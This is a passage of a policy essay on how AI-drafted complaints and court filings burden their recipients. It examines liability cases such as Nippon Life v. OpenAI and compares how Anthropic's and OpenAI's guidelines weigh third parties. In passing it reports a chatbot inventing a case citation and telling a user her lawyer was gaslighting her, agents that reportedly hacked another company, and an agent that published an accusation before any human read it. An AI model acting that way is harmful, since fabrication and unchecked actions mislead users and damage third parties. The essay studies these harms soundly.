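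The surveys' average time losses look small compared with the burden public bodies describe, partly because that burden is so uneven. An average loss of 1.3 hours a month across all desk workers is compatible with a few people being swamped, especially those who must accept messages from anyone. Office workers can also ask a colleague what a memo means or tell them to stop sending such memos, which the European Ombudsman can't do with 3,490 complainants. The Freelancer.com figures are closer to what the public bodies describe, with more than twice as many applications and longer text in each, but an employer there can ignore most of the applications.

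The experiments cast doubt on caseworkers' estimates of how many letters involve AI. If readers recognise fewer than half of AI-altered posts, caseworkers will miss lightly edited letters and may count some that people wrote alone. A caseworker's complaint about a 300-page submission does not depend on such an estimate, because the pages take just as long to read whoever wrote them.

Measuring how long readers take would connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers could give caseworkers letters containing the same facts, some written with AI and some without, and record how long each takes to resolve and how often the caseworker gets it right. Shin and colleagues' experiments on complaints came close to this design, but measured whether people would offer compensation. AI-assisted letters might well save time in simple cases because they are clearer, but take longer to resolve when the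 AI has added legal material, and an average across both would hide the difference.

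## Who is liable when an AI-drafted message does damage

People are generally responsible for what they sign and send, whatever tool they used to write it. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule to a self-represented plaintiff who appeared to have cited invented cases. The court did not punish him, but wrote that self-represented litigants must still "shoulder responsibility" for the accuracy of their filings, as Pierga reports in *GPT, Esquire* (2026).

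The rule often leaves the recipient without compensation. Many senders have little money, and most losses are too small to sue over. A property manager who spends three hours disproving a tenant's accusation may lose less than a lawyer would charge to write one letter. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so even someone who defeats a baseless claim must cover their legal fees unless the judge orders the other side to pay them.

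If only the sender is liable, a developer has little financial reason to care about recipients. It loses customers if its drafts get them fined, but not if its drafts are too long or waste a caseworker's time. Some recipients have therefore started trying to hold the developer responsible.

### The Nippon Life case

The main test of that approach is a lawsuit that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed against OpenAI in a Chicago federal court on 4 March 2026. It concerns court papers filed by Graciela Dela Torre, who had disability insurance from Nippon through her employer. Nippon did not name her as a defendant (National Law Review, *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise*, 2026). According to the complaint, she has consistently described herself as impoverished.

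Most of what follows is Nippon's allegation. Nippon stopped paying Dela Torre's benefits in November 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she accepted a settlement and gave up all claims connected with the policy. The judge then dismissed the case with prejudice.

On 3 January 2025 she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied four days later that it contained no errors and that nobody could reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and had ChatGPT draft a motion to reopen the case, partly on the ground that they had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

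The judge denied the motion in February, finding that she had simply had second thoughts. By then she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to that case. Besides the motion to reopen, Nippon lists 30 filings in the first case and 57 in the second, and attributes all of them to ChatGPT. One cited a 2013 South Carolina ruling that Nippon says does not exist. When someone asked ChatGPT about the case by name, it described the same ruling and gave the same citation. Other filings accused Nippon's in-house lawyer, Justin Wax Jacobs, of forgery, and demanded proof of his injuries after he asked for more time because of an accident.

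Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per filing. It wants OpenAI to pay the $300,000 plus $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois, which could affect everyone in the state who asks ChatGPT for legal help, including people with good claims.

### What Nippon has to prove

Nippon's first claim is interference with a contract. Nippon has to show that a valid contract existed, that OpenAI knew about it, that OpenAI intentionally and without justification induced Dela Torre to break it, that she broke it as a result, and that Nippon suffered a loss. The contract and the loss are the easiest to show, since a judge has already upheld the settlement and Nippon has legal bills. Inducement is much harder because, by the complaint's dates, Dela Torre wanted to challenge the settlement four days before she showed ChatGPT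 her lawyer's letter. Nippon's best evidence is ChatGPT's answer about gaslighting, because it may have removed the one adviser telling her to stop.

The second claim is abuse of process, which means using court procedures for a purpose they were not designed for. Nippon has to show that Dela Torre had an ulterior motive and used the court's procedures improperly. Its strongest example is a subpoena she issued in the closed case, which gave the company five days to hand over documents, including confidential legal communications. Nippon infers from the angry tone of her filings that her motive was revenge.

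Nippon must then connect OpenAI to the abuse. National Law Review suggests Nippon could do this by showing that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings. That seems too generous to Nippon, because its complaint describes liability for people who "knowingly participated, aided, or abetted". The complaint doesn't quote any conversation in which Dela Torre told ChatGPT that she wanted to harass the company. The four precedents it cites for holding outsiders liable come from courts outside Illinois.

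The third claim is that OpenAI practised law without a licence. Illinois courts define legal practice broadly enough to include preparing court papers and advising clients. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, argues that the claim would easily succeed if an unlicensed friend had given Dela Torre the same help. But Nippon sued under the Attorney Act, a nineteenth-century law written for unlicensed individuals, rather than a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit.

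Nippon can point to its legal costs, which gives it an advantage over an earlier plaintiff. In 2023 a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a law firm's suit against DoNotPay, which called itself a robot lawyer, because the firm had not adequately alleged lost clients or reputational harm, according to ABA Journal's *Judge tosses UPL suit against 'robot lawyer' DoNotPay*. It is less clear that a licensing law entitles Nippon to recover its costs. Kalish quotes an 1841 Illinois decision that said the licensing requirement protects the litigant from "the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders", and the litigant in this case was Dela Torre, Nippon's opponent.

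### OpenAI's defence and Nippon's reply

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

OpenAI's main argument is that ChatGPT is a tool that "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", according to a filing quoted in RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. The company argues that Dela Torre had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do it, and that the judges in her cases could decide whether her arguments were any good. It adds that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI also says Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse the product, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company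 of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it promotes ChatGPT as a way for people without lawyers to get justice while describing it as a word predictor that cannot give legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a book of legal forms also helps people although it has no understanding of the law. But the comparison with a passive tool is limited, because a book can't read a lawyer's letter to his client and tell her that he is manipulating her.

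Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. It argued that the necessary intent lay in how OpenAI trained the model, and alleged that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. It also cited OpenAI's account of an incident in which a group of AI agents hacked into another company. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which seems to imply more than word prediction.

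Nippon relied on *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) for a theory of intent. The paper argues that courts have never needed to look inside a mind to find intent, since they infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. It proposes attributing an AI system's conduct to the people or companies behind it, and supports this with experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal after repeated failures and invented negotiating tactics that nobody had programmed. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough to show intent and that the question is whether the AI desired the outcome.

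Gervais and Nay's theory is a good answer to the objection that software has no mind, but it gives less support to the claim that OpenAI intended this breach. Their experiments concern agents pursuing assigned goals, whereas ChatGPT was answering Dela Torre's requests. They also explain that, under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for foreseeable harm from a deliberate design even if it didn't want anyone to get hurt, but product liability is not among Nippon's three claims. Nippon's case is therefore strongest on OpenAI's responsibility for the design and weakest on knowledge and intent, which its first two claims require.

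Making liability depend on knowledge could also discourage developers from monitoring chats, if monitoring gives them legal knowledge of every contract a user mentions. OpenAI has already argued in another case, over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Gervais and Nay mention a partial remedy from criminal law, which treats deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it.

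On 29 October 2025 OpenAI changed its policies to forbid the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, and Nippon argues that OpenAI's failure to do so sooner shows complicity. US federal courts generally do not allow later precautions as proof of earlier fault, because developers would hesitate to improve a product if every new precaution could be used against them.

### Defamation

People have already sued developers over false accusations that chatbots generated about them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and its answer falsely stated that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe the claim and never published it. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT included warnings to users about errors.

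In that case, the developer's system gave the false statement to a user who had seen the warnings. When a user sends a letter containing an AI-drafted accusation, the recipient sees no such warnings, so the accusation may do more damage. But the user chose to send it and may have supplied most of the facts, so the developer could reasonably argue that the user published it. That argument is weaker if the assistant invented the accusation, and weaker still if an agent published it before any human had read it, as reportedly happened to the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh.

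The law also deliberately protects some false statements. Litigation privilege shields what people say in court papers, so that fear of being sued over those statements does not stop them from going to court. Nippon calls several of Dela Torre's claims about it defamatory, including her claim that regulators found it had failed to pay benefits on a million policies. But it did not sue for defamation, and it complains that she made such statements "behind the protective curtain of litigation privilege".

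Liability for defamation encourages developers to warn users and to limit what a chatbot will write about named people. Warnings to users do little for recipients. Limits on naming people would prevent some false accusations, but a tenant cannot complain effectively about a property manager without naming them.

### Product liability

Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* treats Nippon's case as really about a defective product. On this view, the defect is that OpenAI built ChatGPT without a mechanism for refusing to go beyond general legal information. The paper compares the case with two March 2026 verdicts against Meta. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety, which led to $375 million in penalties. A California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligently designing their platforms.

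A claim about design may also avoid Section 230, a US law that protects online companies from liability for what other people post. Gervais and Nay think that protection is especially weak for a chatbot, because it generates the text itself. They discuss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. The judge treated the chatbot as a product and let the case proceed.

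These precedents help Nippon less than they appear to. They concern harm to the product's users, many of them children, whereas Nippon is a third party that lost money. US product liability law mainly covers injuries and property damage, and often excludes purely financial losses such as legal bills. The harm also depended on Dela Torre's own decisions to file, and it arose in a court system designed to reject bad arguments.

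If courts did allow such claims, the incentives would depend on what the courts required of developers. Suppose 1,000 people each pay a developer $20 for help with court papers. A hundred of them each win $5,000 they were owed, and 20 file baseless papers that each cost an opponent $10,000. For $5 per user, the developer could look up every citation and warn people whose cases are already closed, which would prevent half the baseless filings.

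| Rule (invented figures) | Developer's most profitable choice | Developer's profit | Opponents' unpaid losses | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Help without checks | $20,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Liability for failing to make reasonable checks | Help with checks | $15,000 | $100,000 | $395,000 |
| Liability for all harm | Refuse to help | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The developer refuses under the strictest rule because it would pay for the harm but receive almost none of the benefit. It could instead charge each user at least $105 to cover the checks and the remaining claims, but that would exclude many people who cannot afford a lawyer. Liability for carelessness works best here, although opponents still bear half their original losses.

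That result depends on courts choosing the right precaution. If a court decided that a reasonable developer would refuse all personal legal questions, as Stanford Law School's argument implies, liability for carelessness would also lead to refusal. A narrower standard would fit Dela Torre's case better. Checking citations would have caught the invented ruling but prevented few of her other filings. Nippon would have benefited more if ChatGPT had explained that Dela Torre's lawyer was probably right about the settlement, which would also have spared her months of hopeless litigation.

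### Licensing laws and new bills

Licensing laws create the strongest incentive to refuse, because they forbid unlicensed advice whether or not it is good. A developer could make ChatGPT's legal answers more accurate than many lawyers' and still break such a law. According to Thomson Reuters, when the US Federal Trade Commission settled with DoNotPay in 2024, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson doubted that aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a computer could give accurate legal advice.

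A New York bill would extend the licensing approach to chatbots. As introduced in April 2025, it would make a company pay damages if its chatbot gave a "substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed professional may give. The company could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. An amended version went to the state Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 but has not passed, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

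Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) predicts that companies would respond to the bill by disabling legal help, which would hurt people without lawyers most. It also criticises an exemption for developers that license their models to other companies. Under this exemption, OpenAI could be liable for ChatGPT, which it runs itself, but not for another company's chatbot built on the same model. The bill might also do little for recipients, because it is unclear whether they could sue. StateScoop describes it as letting users sue, while Bloomberg Government reads it as giving that right to the general public, which would include someone in Nippon's position.

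Free speech law may limit how far states can restrict unlicensed legal advice. Upsolve, an organisation that helps people facing debt collection, challenged New York's rules because it wanted people without law licences to give advice. In September 2025 a federal appeals court lifted an order protecting the programme and told the lower court to decide whether the state's rules pass a less demanding test, according to Pro Bono Institute's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law*.

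Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, the office that regulates its lawyers adopted a policy of giving low priority to cases that accuse developers of legal-help tools of practicing law without a license, according to EDRM's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law* (2026). The policy makes developers less likely to withhold help, but it binds only that office and would not stop an opponent from suing.

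According to Utah Courts' *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), reformers in New York and Tennessee want more lasting protection, modelled on a Texas law, for AI legal tools that make certain disclosures. People without lawyers would keep access to the tools, and developers would have a clear rule to follow. But a disclosure to the user doesn't inform the opponent who receives the filing. Legislators could also protect recipients by requiring developers to check that the cases cited in a draft exist.

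## Whose interests an assistant should weigh

The law leaves most recipients without compensation, so a lot depends on what the assistant writes. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks for the strongest possible complaint, citing every law that might apply. The caseworker who has to look up those laws, the property manager she names and the tenants waiting behind her have no say in what the assistant writes. There are four main views of how much it should weigh their interests. It could serve the tenant alone, accept the limits that bind a lawyer, count everyone's interests equally, or choose the reply that works best across everyone who sends the same request.

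### Serving the user alone

On the simplest view, the assistant writes what the tenant asks for and leaves it to institutions to protect other people. The housing office can reject a bad complaint, the property manager can answer it, and a court can penalise someone who abuses its procedures. The office and the court hear both sides, but the assistant has heard only the tenant, so if it held back for the manager's sake, it would be settling part of the dispute on one side's account. The tenant also signs the letter and is responsible for its contents.

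There is also a political argument for this view. If more than a billion people use an assistant and it puts less effort into causes it judges undeserving, its developer gains great influence over whose grievances are heard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, because OpenAI would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business.

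The weakness of this view is that institutions have to read a document before they can protect anyone from it. A judge who throws out a fabricated citation protects the opponent, but only after somebody has spent hours finding it, and Avianca's lawyers recovered nothing for that work. No other institution protects the housing office from having to spend time reading.

### The limits on a lawyer

Lawyers also speak for one side, and their profession has rules about what they owe to everyone else. The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states have adopted in varying forms. Rule 3.1 forbids frivolous claims, but it allows a lawyer to file before she has all the evidence, argue for a change in the law or pursue a case she expects to lose. Rule 3.3 forbids her from knowingly making a false statement to a court or offering evidence she knows to be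 false. It also requires her to tell the court about binding precedent against her client if the other side has not cited it.

Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer from knowingly making false statements of material fact or law to others, which would usually include a housing office. She generally doesn't have to volunteer facts that help the other side. Rule 4.4 forbids tactics with "no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay, or burden a third person".

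A lawyer who followed these rules would write a forceful, one-sided letter for the tenant. She would not cite laws that could not plausibly apply. She would not write that the manager had ignored every call if she knew he had returned one, but she could leave out the tenant's late rent. This model is attractive because she never has to decide who deserves to win. The same limits apply to good and bad claims, so a client can be frank with her.

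A lawyer differs from an assistant in two ways. She can ask for the repair records and question her client, and she could lose her licence. She also charges for her time, which limits how much she sends. Rule 4.4 does little to limit load, because even a 27-page complaint about bin collection has some purpose besides burdening the council. The profession had little need for a stricter rule because few clients would pay a lawyer to write such a complaint. If an assistant took on a lawyer's duties without charging a lawyer's fees, third parties would lose most of their protection against load, though they would still be protected against falsehood.

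### Counting everyone equally

An impartial assistant drafting a tenant's complaint would give the caseworker's time and the manager's reputation the same weight as the tenant's interests. The tenant's only claim to special treatment is that she opened the chat. Someone further back in the queue may have a colder flat and have written by hand, without an assistant's help. If the assistant can foresee that the complaint will harm other people more than it helps her, loyalty to her seems a poor reason to write it.

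But the assistant rarely knows enough to work this out. In the invented housing office, a small claim was worth £90 on average and a weak one £20, and each cost about £33 to write and read. An assistant that could tell the two apart would help with the small claims and refuse the weak ones. One that couldn't would have to use the average for all 220, £32.73, which is about 60p less than the cost. It would then refuse all of them, including the 40 tenants with small claims, who had a 60% chance of winning. If it also couldn't recognise the 80 strong claims, the average would rise to £88 and it would help everyone. Whether tenants with good claims got help would depend on the assistant's guess about which group they belonged to.

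Impartiality would also give users a reason to be less frank. A tenant who knew the assistant was weighing the manager's interests against hers might leave out the awkward facts or exaggerate the rest. If she did not know, she might send a weaker letter than she realized.

### One reply for everyone who asks

A popular assistant answers thousands of tenants who ask for much the same thing, whereas a human adviser writes one letter at a time. The assistant's usual approach therefore works like a policy, and the developer can choose the approach that gives the best results for the whole group.

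Suppose a letter that cites every possible law takes an hour to read, as in the earlier example, while a short one that cites two clearly relevant laws takes 20 minutes. The office still receives 300 complaints a month and has 100 hours to read them.

| Each month, same staff (invented figures) | All letters long | Half long, half short | All letters short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reading time | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
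| Complaints read | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Complaints upheld | 27 | about 41 | 81 |
| Added to the backlog | 200 | 150 | 0 |

Short letters help the office as much as tripling its staff would. Tenants benefit most, because they no longer wait a year for an answer. Even a developer that cared only about its users would therefore have reason to prefer short letters.

A single tenant might still do better with a long letter. Suppose length impresses the caseworker and raises the tenant's chance of success by three percentage points, which is worth £12 on a £400 claim. The extra 40 minutes of reading costs the office £20. If an assistant considers each request separately and only for the user's benefit, it will write the long letter every time. Once every tenant sends a long letter, none stands out and the backlog returns.

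A choice made for the whole group can be wrong for the person asking. A tenant whose case depends on an obscure regulation, for example, needs a letter that cites it. Keeping letters short therefore works better as a default she can override than as a fixed rule.

### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. It distinguishes Claude's "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people whose interests Claude should take into account. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. The tenant is therefore a principal, while the caseworker and the manager are not. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party "without representing their interests", which is very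 close to a lawyer's position.

Another passage sounds more impartial, since under it Claude must try to act in the way that is "most beneficial" when a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties. But the same sentence compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without violating the safety codes that protect others. A contractor follows limits that someone else has set to protect the neighbours, rather than balancing their interests against the client's himself. Overall, the document is closest to the bounded advocate.

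Askell and colleagues also use the policy argument, which asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to find the best response to all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt others. It can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because the harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

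Under this exercise, Claude would write the tenant's letter, since she means no harm and one complaint does little. But the exercise leaves out how complaints add up. All 1,000 senders may be honest, yet their letters may go to the same few offices. Askell and colleagues list several factors for weighing a harm, including its probability, its severity, its reversibility and how many people it affects, but they don't list many small harms to the same person. The exercise would account for the workload if Claude also imagined one caseworker opening all 1,000 letters.

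Askell and colleagues give falsehood far more attention, but they leave a gap here too. Claude should not tell even white lies, but this standard covers only what Claude sincerely asserts as its own view. A persuasive essay requested by a user is a "performative" assertion, because Claude and the user both know that it does not express Claude's opinion. The tenant knows this about her letter, but the caseworker is not part of her conversation with Claude. Askell and colleagues leave such cases to their guidance on avoiding harm, and do not want Claude to help anyone make defamatory claims about real people.

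An invented regulation is easier to rule out, because if Claude presents it to the tenant as a law that applies, it misleads her as well as the caseworker. Honesty toward the user therefore also protects the caseworker.

Askell and colleagues generally hold Claude to a higher standard for things it does without instructions. If a tenant says the manager never called back and Claude's draft accuses the manager of deliberate neglect, Claude has added that accusation without being asked. They also treat direct harm as generally worse than harm that Claude only makes easier for someone else, so Claude should take more care over a letter it sends directly than over one the tenant can read first.

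### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the October 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" and told it to obey them except in specific categories. OpenAI also considered outsiders, listing damaging false information about a person among the errors to avoid and giving sending an email as an example of an action that is hard to undo.

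On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around the five values announced in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms. This wording gives a caseworker more standing than the earlier description of the assistant as a tool.

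Even so, faithfulness to human intent remains the Spec's foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The Spec is therefore still closest to serving the user, though its hard limits and new language about care move it somewhat toward the bounded advocate.

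One passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz quotes concerns a user who is about to send an angry email. GPT can help the user reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The reason for speaking up is that the user may regret the email. The passage does not mention the recipient.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email has this problem, because sender and recipient are usually both better off if it isn't sent. The tenant's case is harder, because she may never regret an unfair accusation if it frightens the manager into fixing her boiler.

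The Spec also has the same gap over falsehood as Anthropic's constitution. In March 2026, OpenAI described truthfulness as a default that a user can change only by explicit instruction, which keeps the change "transparent and legible". But the change is transparent only to the tenant who gives the instruction, because the caseworker never sees it.

The new values, at least as Newsroom America summarises them, cover the load a message puts on its reader but don't name it. An hour of reading is a foreseeable consequence of a long letter, and a backlog is one of the caseworker's circumstances, but GPT has to make that connection itself. The connection is easier to make for agents than for drafts, which have no side effects until someone sends them. OpenAI wants a model to keep the side effects of its actions proportionate to its objective, which should count against an agent sending forty emails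 where one would do.

In October, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level, where nobody can override it, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can. Mowshowitz reports Claude Opus's assessment that the move changes nothing in practice, because of what users could already do, but still regrets it. The change concerns users who tell an agent to stop asking and just respond, as the operator of the matplotlib agent did.

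Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe, so the documents are better evidence of what the companies intend than of the messages a tenant will receive.

### A letter that serves both sides

The tenant assumes that a complaint citing every law is the strongest one, a mistake the assistant can correct without taking anyone's side. At a housing office, ten doubtful references are more likely to obscure the two that matter than to strengthen the complaint, and one that turns out to be wrong gives the manager an easy reply. Askell and colleagues distinguish a user's immediate desires, in this case a long list of laws, from her final goals, in this case a working boiler.

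The assistant should therefore check that each law exists, is in force where she lives and covers heating. It should put the dates, the fault and the repair she wants at the top, and separate what she saw from what she infers. "I left messages on 4, 9 and 15 January and have had no reply" is stronger than "he deliberately ignored me" because she can prove it with her phone, and it is fairer to the manager, whose voicemail may have been broken.

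All four views support these changes. An assistant that served only the tenant would make them to help her win, a bounded advocate would make them to avoid false statements, and an impartial assistant would make them to save the caseworker's time. The changes also suit everyone else who sends the same request. The views agree less about length. The experiments by Shin and colleagues did not rule out that length itself persuades, so a shorter message might be slightly less persuasive.

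The assistant should also tell her what it has done. Askell and colleagues object to helping with "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why", and quietly dropping ten laws would be an example. The assistant could give her the short letter with a separate list of the laws it left out and a line on why each one probably doesn't apply. If she still wants them in, it can add those with a plausible connection to her case. In court she may have good reason to insist, since a litigant who leaves out an argument at the start can lose the right to raise it later, but a housing complaint rarely carries that risk.

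### The twentieth complaint

Better drafting doesn't remove every conflict between the user's interests and other people's. Suppose the tenant has already sent nineteen complaints and asks for another. She may be right that persistence works. If the office repairs her boiler to stop the letters, she moves ahead of people who complained once and waited, and she gains largely by making them wait longer.

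An assistant that served only her would write the letter. A lawyer would want to know what had happened to the other nineteen letters. If the office never answered and the flat is still cold, another letter clearly has a purpose. If the office has investigated, decided and closed the matter, and nothing has changed since, another letter would probably only take up time. Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges something similar. An impartial assistant would need to know how many other people were waiting and how urgent their problems were, but it could not learn this from her chat.

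A more practical approach is to consider everyone who might ask for a twentieth complaint letter to the same office. Some are dealing with an incompetent office, and others cannot accept a fair decision. Asking what the office said last time helps the assistant tell them apart without insulting either group. The first group needs a single letter that lists the unanswered complaints and asks for a decision by a certain date, or advice on whether an ombudsman can take the case. The second group needs frank advice that another letter is unlikely to change anything.

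If the tenant hears this and still wants the letter, the assistant should usually write it and keep it short. The case for refusing is strong only if she has made clear that she wants to wear the office down, which Rule 4.4 forbids. The office still bears some burden, but a wrong refusal would leave someone without heating.

The assistant also has to know that this is the twentieth complaint, which it may not if she starts a new chat each time. According to Constantin, the revised Spec has new guidance on using past chats and memories. An assistant with memory could notice the pattern and attach the earlier dates to the new letter, which would help both her and the caseworker. Using the same memory to limit her complaints would be much harder to defend, because the developer would be deciding how often a citizen may write to a public office.

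### An accusation the assistant cannot check

Suppose she says that the manager switched off the boiler on purpose to force her out. The office needs to hear this urgently if it is true, but if it is false, a man who did nothing wrong has a serious allegation on his file. The assistant has no way to find out which it is, so it can't use a rule against defamation to decide whether to include the allegation, because a statement is defamatory only if it is false.

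A lawyer could pass on the accusation if she had some basis for it and did not know it was false. An impartial assistant would try to estimate how likely it was to be true from only one person's account. Refusing all such requests would silence the tenants whose complaints most need to be heard, but stating every accusation as fact would harm managers who are wrongly accused when a boiler simply breaks.

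The assistant's best reply is to ask her why she thinks so and put her answer in the letter. She might write that the boiler stopped the day after she refused a rent increase, that the neighbours' boilers kept working, that she believes the manager turned hers off and that she wants the office to investigate. The caseworker then knows what to check, and the manager knows what to answer. This doesn't protect the manager if she invents the facts. Askell and colleagues point out that a user who gives false context to get help takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm, which is reasonable but doesn't repair the manager's reputation.

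It matters a lot who receives the accusation. A housing office can hear the manager's side before it acts, but the manager's employer or readers of a public post may not bother to. The lawyers' rules make a similar distinction. When a judge hears only one side, Rule 3.3 requires the lawyer to disclose all the material facts she knows, including those that hurt her client, because no opponent is there to supply them. An assistant could apply the same principle by helping the user complain to the office, but asking for more evidence or suggesting that she leave out the manager's name before helping with a public post.

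### Objections to restraint

The assistant hears only one side. This is a good objection to impartial weighing, which depends on facts that only the other side has, but a much weaker objection to the changes to the tenant's letter. The assistant doesn't need the manager's account to check whether a regulation exists or to notice that "he ignored me" is an inference. It can also ask the tenant how the manager is likely to reply, which prepares her for the answer and may bring out a fact she had forgotten.

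A more serious worry is that restraint falls hardest on people with no other help. A wealthy tenant whom the assistant refuses can hire a lawyer, while a poor one may give up, and there is good evidence that AI helps people who struggle to write. One way to limit the unfairness is for the assistant to write any letter that a careful lawyer would send for a paying client. It would still refuse to invent facts or harass people, but it would write most complaints, even a tenant's twentieth, because a rich tenant could pay a lawyer to write them. The assistant should also give some weight to the other people waiting in the queue, since many of them are poor and have no other help either, and they benefit when somebody else's letter is shorter.

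The property company probably has AI too, so a tenant with a restrained assistant could be outmatched. Limits on falsehood don't disadvantage her much, because an invented citation will hurt her more than it used to if the company can check every citation in seconds. Limits on length are harder to justify if the company sends 40 pages, because she may need a long answer. The assistant should consider what she is replying to before deciding how much to write.

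A bounded advocate is also preferable to an impartial assistant because the other party may be using an AI too. Askell and colleagues foresee Claude negotiating against an AI agent that represents someone else, possibly another copy of Claude. Honest advocates loyal to different people can still bargain, whereas two impartial copies would in effect settle the dispute themselves, which neither person had asked them to do.

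If the office used AI to summarise complaints, extra pages would take less staff time and the argument for brevity would weaken. But someone would still have to inspect the boiler and hear the manager's side.

Finally, if one assistant refuses, the user can turn to a less careful one. The tenant might then send a longer letter with invented law in it, leaving the caseworker worse off than if the first assistant had helped. Askell and colleagues accept part of this argument, because they tell Claude to consider how much difference its help makes. But they want Claude to hesitate over instructions for making dangerous gases even if the user could find the information elsewhere. Without such a limit, an assistant could justify helping with almost anything.

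For ordinary complaints, the risk of losing the user is a reason to improve the letter instead of refusing to write it. Few tenants will leave an assistant because it checked the law and made their case clearer. This can also help even if some developers don't cooperate. In the housing office example, the staff read 50% more complaints when only half the letters were short, and some of the extra complaints came from tenants who had used the other assistant.

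## How a developer can measure effects it does not see

A developer that trained its assistant to write shorter letters could confirm from its own records that the letters had become shorter, but not that caseworkers were getting through them faster. Chat records usually end when the user copies the draft. To learn more, the developer has to collect evidence outside the chat, and it can use a rough calculation to decide which evidence to collect first.

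### The cost as a sum

For one kind of message, such as complaints to public bodies, the time that an assistant's drafts cost other people is roughly:

outside cost = drafts made × share sent × (reading time + chance of a false claim × time to check it)

"Reading time" includes the routine checks a caseworker makes on any letter, such as looking up references that prove correct. "Time to check" means the extra work a false claim causes, including work for anyone falsely accused.

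The table applies the sum to an imaginary assistant that drafts about a million complaints a month. With every term at its middle value, the burden on third parties is about 169,000 hours a month. The fifth column shows how much that total changes when one term is set to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Term (invented figures) | Low | Middle | High | Hours a month | Does the chat log contain it? |
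|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts made | 0.9 million | 1 million | 1.1 million | 152,000 to 186,000 | Yes |
| Share sent | 20% | 40% | 80% | 85,000 to 339,000 | Rarely |
| Reading time | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 69,000 to 436,000 | Only the draft's length |
| Chance of a false claim | 2% | 6% | 20% | 145,000 to 253,000 | Partly |
| Time to check it | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 4 hours | 145,000 to 229,000 | No |

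The total ranges from 16,800 hours if every term is low to about 1.6 million if every term is high, a 94-fold difference. The log gives a good figure only for the number of drafts, which contributes least to this uncertainty. Reading time contributes most, followed by the share of drafts sent.

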